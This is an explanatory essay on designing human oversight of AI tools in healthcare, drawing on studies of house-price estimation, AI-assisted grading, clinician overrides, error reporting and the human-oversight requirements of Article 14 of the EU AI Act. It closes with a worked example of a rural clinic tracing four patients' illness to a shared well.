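People who don't know which facts a model receives can't easily tell whether their own information is new to it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) notes that workers at a child abuse hotline were unsure what information their tool had. The paper then tests whether prompts could help, using house prices as the test case.

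In one study, 664 people in the United States estimated house prices with the help of a model. They practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated another 12 without feedback. They saw eight facts about each house. The model lacked three of these: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. With all eight, it would have been 80.6 per cent accurate instead of 69.8 per cent.

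The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group received no prompt, and another received a single message before the practice round that named the three missing facts. The third received the same message, plus a reminder beside every house with the missing facts highlighted. The table shows how much closer their estimates were to the real price than the model's.

| Prompts | Average improvement on the model |
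|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| One message at the start | $15,560 |
| Message at the start and a reminder beside every house | $20,226 |

People in all three groups improved on the model, but neither kind of prompt made them significantly more accurate than people who had none. The reminders did change how experienced house-hunters worked. Many of those without reminders relied mainly on their own reading of the facts, while those with reminders were more likely to combine the model's estimate with information it lacked. One participant started from the model's price, assumed that it reflected average bathrooms and materials, and adjusted the price for the actual ones. This is close to the private information adjustment that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed.

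Among the 492 less experienced participants, the single message at the start increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that general awareness of missing information led these people to make adjustments that did more harm than good, and that reminders about specific facts prevented this. A hospital that mentions the information a model lacks only once, in a training session, may therefore do less good than it expects.

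Prompts could not help much in the experiment because there were only eight facts to consider, and the practice round taught even unprompted people to take the bathrooms and the materials into account. A doctor who uses a model with hundreds of inputs might benefit more, or she might stop reading a message that she sees 60 times a day. Participants also received the missing facts in a table, whereas a doctor has to notice that a patient is pale. The experiment took place online, so it does not show whether prompts improve decisions at work.

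### Choosing which cases people review

People overseeing a system often start by redoing its work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had sent them back to their old grading habits. They suggested concentrating instead on answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and students who might fail because of a wrong mark. One wanted to start with the marks in which the AI had the least confidence, "where they need me most". Two groups designed a screen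 with no accept button for individual tests, to discourage users from regrading everything.

Faas and colleagues were collecting experiences and design ideas, so the workshops do not show which approach finds the most wrong marks. Redoing the work is still useful because it gives the grader a judgment that doesn't depend on the AI's. She could get much of that benefit by grading ten random answers before seeing the AI's marks, and still have time to look for problems in the rest.

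*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, proposes a stricter division of labour. Hospitals would accept a system's output where they predict it is probably right, reject it where they predict it is probably wrong, and send only borderline cases to people. This saves time, but a system's confidence is a poor guide to whether a practitioner has information the system lacks. The rural clinic's model could rate all four patients with stomach complaints as low risk with high confidence, because nothing in their records suggests otherwise, and a reviewer who saw only borderline cases would never see them.

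Alur and colleagues' X-ray study points to the same problem, since radiologists' answers were still informative about images on which all eight models agreed. Hospitals could use past records to find groups of patients like these and send them to a doctor. The records can only show where a doctor's judgment might help, so a hospital would have to try the new arrangement to find out whether patients did better.

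Random checks also help, mainly for measuring errors. Suppose a model rates 900 patients as low risk with high confidence, and nine of them are seriously ill. A reviewer who examines 90 of the 900 at random can expect to find about one of the nine. To protect the others, the clinic needs to let any nurse or doctor who has met a patient request a review, whatever the patient's score.

A nurse who saw only difficult cases would also lose her sense of what an ordinary recovery looks like, which she needs to recognise an unusual one. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review, recommends that doctors set aside time to practise without AI.

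### Checking before reversing

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *The BMJ*) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what she believes is a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document why she did not do a biopsy, and she may delay cancer treatment if the tool is right.

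She might do better than either by asking a colleague to examine the images without knowing what she or the tool had concluded, or by repeating the scan a few weeks later. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call such disagreements "particularly thorny", but a further check can settle some of them without anyone first deciding whether to trust the doctor or the tool.

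Checks can also make a mediocre reviewer useful. The reviewer in the break-even example did more harm than good because she corrected 20 of a model's errors but reversed about 28 correct answers. Suppose each of her roughly 48 doubts led instead to a check that is right nine times out of ten. The checks would correct 18 of the 20 errors and reverse about 3 of the 28 correct answers, for a net gain of about 15, even though her doubts are no more accurate than before. At 20 minutes per check, the clinic would spend about 16 hours on them.

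A check works best if it brings in new evidence. A colleague who reads the same misleading summary may make the same mistake, but a laboratory that tests the well water itself is unlikely to. An emergency may leave no time for a check, so a nurse whose patient can't breathe should act at once.

Many hospitals already use this design by letting nurses call a rapid response team on worry alone. The nurse requests an assessment, and the team decides about intensive care. At the Mayo Clinic, most episodes of serious worry merited an assessment, but clinicians often did not come to the bedside. A check can easily fail to happen if it depends on a colleague's willingness to do it.

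### Recording reasons and returning outcomes

The thyroid doctor has to write an explanation only if she disagrees with the tool, which makes agreement the easier choice. A clinic could even this out by asking for a brief reason in a random sample of cases, whether she agrees or not. When she does object, a short menu would help to direct the problem to someone who can fix it:

- A relevant fact is missing.
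- An input is false.
- Local conditions have changed.
- Several cases seem to belong together.
- Something is wrong, but I cannot say what.

The last option lets practitioners record tacit knowledge. Without it, a nurse who is worried but can't explain why has to invent a reason or stay silent.

Recording the reasons for decisions is a common recommendation. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the law for healthcare facilities, suggests "structured override protocols" to reduce automation bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of reasons in its oversight framework. It also lists feedback on past outcomes among the things that help people interpret warning signs correctly.

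Practitioners should get feedback on the outputs they accepted as well as those they rejected, or they will never hear about the errors they let through. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after they saw how their first programs had performed, though practice may also have helped.

Override logs need careful reading. If the rural doctor keeps a patient in for observation and he stays well, nobody can tell from the log whether he would have been fine at home. Someone who overrides a model 12 times in a month and is right five times may just have had bad luck. People can also give the wrong reason for a sound suspicion. And if managers use the log to rank staff, staff will have good reason to stop recording their doubts.

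### Why reviewing one case at a time misses shared problems

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 specialists who deal with medical AI. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which applies computing to patient care, five in law or ethics, three in computer science and three as clinicians. One informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might notice one failure, and she or a colleague might notice another a few months later. Each nurse would see so few of these patients that the failures "might all feel like one offs".

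For example, suppose 40 nurses each see 100 patients a year. Two per cent of the patients belong to a group for which the tool is wrong half the time, and it is wrong for 5 per cent of everyone else. An average nurse sees two patients from the group and one error between them, plus about five errors in her other 98 patients. She has little reason to connect that one error with the group. The hospital has 80 patients from the group and 40 errors among them. If nurses report only a quarter of all errors, the hospital will receive about ten reports about those 80 patients and 49 about the other 3,920, so the reporting rate for the group will be ten times as high as for everyone else.

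A fault that affects everyone can be just as hard to see. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues about a medical institution whose laboratory system had produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense. As in Allegheny County, the people who handled individual cases could not see the overall pattern.

The four patients from the same well present a slightly different problem, because each low score might be reasonable if that patient were the only one with a stomach complaint. A doctor who can only accept or reject one score at a time cannot record that the four cases are significant as a group.

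### Who responds to a doubt?

Most of the specialists in the interviews knew that models get worse over time, but few could say whose job it was to notice. A machine learning researcher doubted it was their job and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to notice to sending every footballer off the field except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum. They found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic institutions that were building it.

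They think the vacuum may suit some institutions, which are not always liable for harm they can claim they didn't know about. The interviews could not prove this interpretation. The researchers recruited a small sample, partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

One participant suggested that hospitals copy a rule for American hospital laboratories and appoint a director for their AI systems. Each certified laboratory must have a director who is the single point of contact, oversees local testing and files reports. The director can delegate the work, but everyone knows who is responsible for it.

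The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which has three layers of oversight, shows where such a person would fit. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct a report about one patient. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers look at many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who sees a problem she can't fix passes it to someone in another layer who can. The researchers warn that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting AI agents, so developers may have to build limits into these systems before anyone uses them.

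A reporting route based on these ideas could have five steps:

1. Anyone who works with the system can record a doubt in less than a minute, with the patient, the place and one of the reasons from the menu.
2. A program groups doubts from all sites and compares each group with the number expected.
3. A named person, with a named deputy, reads new doubts every day and has to reply within a fixed time.
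4. That person can order a check, warn other sites or suspend the system.
5. Everyone who reported the problem learns what the investigation found.

Staff may be more willing to use a reporting system if they can see one another's reports. One group in Faas and colleagues' study designed a "Board of Shame" where graders could share strange answers, and its members said they would find it fun and motivating.

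Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point out three drawbacks of relying on user reports: reporting adds to the work of busy clinicians, patients may be harmed before anyone notices a fault, and staff lose trust in a model once its errors become obvious. They want hospitals to choose stable models, plan for known changes and monitor performance automatically, with user reports as a last resort. That order makes sense for a fault in the data, but less so for a change like the closed pharmacy, which a doctor would probably notice first.

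### The four patients, from first doubt to correction

Suppose the rural clinic adopts this design. For each of the first two patients with stomach complaints, the doctor enters "low" as her own judgment before seeing the model's score, which is also low. By the time she has spoken to the fourth, she knows that all four drink from the same well. Beside each score, she sees a reminder that the model has no information about water, food or the day's other patients.

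She leaves the scores alone for now. She records a single doubt covering all four patients, choosing "several cases seem to belong together" and adding "same well". Then she asks the patients to stay until the afternoon, takes stool samples and sends a water sample to a laboratory. She also asks patients with other complaints where they get their water, to find out how common it is to use that well.

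The regional officer named on the form reads the doubt at ten o'clock. Complaints of this kind have not risen across the region, but a neighbouring clinic has recorded a doubt about two patients from the same village. The officer phones both clinics and asks villagers to boil their water until the results arrive, but does not say the well has made anyone ill.

The next day the laboratory finds the same harmful bacteria in the water and in samples from three of the four patients. The officer closes the well. The doctor raises the patients' risk ratings, and the two clinics contact eleven other villagers whom the model had rated low risk that week. Someone reviewing each score separately would have had no reason to call them.

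The model still has the same weakness, so its developers add the number of similar complaints from the same water source in the past week as an input. They also start collecting data to test whether this improves its predictions. Until they finish testing, the clinics send every patient from a village with an unresolved doubt to a doctor, whatever the patient's score.

If the water had been clean, the clinic would have used a few samples and several hours of observation to check the doctor's doubt, and she would have received that result too.

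Health services have tried parts of this sequence in practice. ICARES pooled diagnoses from many Dutch doctors, and CONCERN made signs of nurses' concern visible to the whole team. Neither project tested a way for staff to report doubts about an AI system. Gaube and colleagues filled in their framework's template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but a fall in errors would be stronger evidence that it improves oversight.

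### Can a clinician in the loop keep patients safe?

Toro-Tobon argues that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The arrangement assumes that clinicians already short of time and attention can also catch errors in systems whose workings they can't see. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh calls it "symbolic reassurance". According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II thinks regulators rely on it too much and urges them to reduce clinicians' role in overseeing AI.

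In a commentary, researchers at Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam are more hopeful about what clinicians can do once conditions improve. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they think involving a clinician provides meaningful oversight only if she has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. They agree with the *BMJ* article that hospitals should not depend on individual vigilance.

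Time is probably the hardest condition to meet. If a doctor receives 200 outputs a day and needs two minutes to assess each one properly, she will spend six hours and forty minutes on them. No hospital can spare a doctor for that long, so at best doctors can properly assess a small share of outputs. This supports Price's case for a smaller role and makes the choice of cases more important. Others have to do the rest of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers responsible for documenting a system's limits and validating updates, and hospitals responsible for local testing, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians would interpret outputs in light of the patient's circumstances.

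Some writers doubt that people add much even then. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems working alone can outperform people who use the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. It acknowledges that these tasks do not reflect the full range of clinical practice. They also provide little evidence about the value of unrecorded information.

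The four conditions also leave out local knowledge. A temporary doctor could understand the model, have plenty of time and be free to overrule it, but not know that the four patients share a well. A clinic that depends on this kind of knowledge has to consider who is on duty, and whether a newcomer can easily ask someone who knows the district.

### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias. The European Commission's online copy of the text, *Article 14*, adds that they must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop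 the system safely. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 14 does not explicitly require domain or local knowledge. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, says that overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority". Competence could include knowing medicine or a particular ward, but the abilities listed in Article 14 mostly concern the AI system itself, and they do not include having enough time. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since wrong advice still lowered the scores of doctors trained to evaluate a language model's answers. A hospital that wants overseers who know its patients will itself have to make that knowledge part of the job.

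These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, delayed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.
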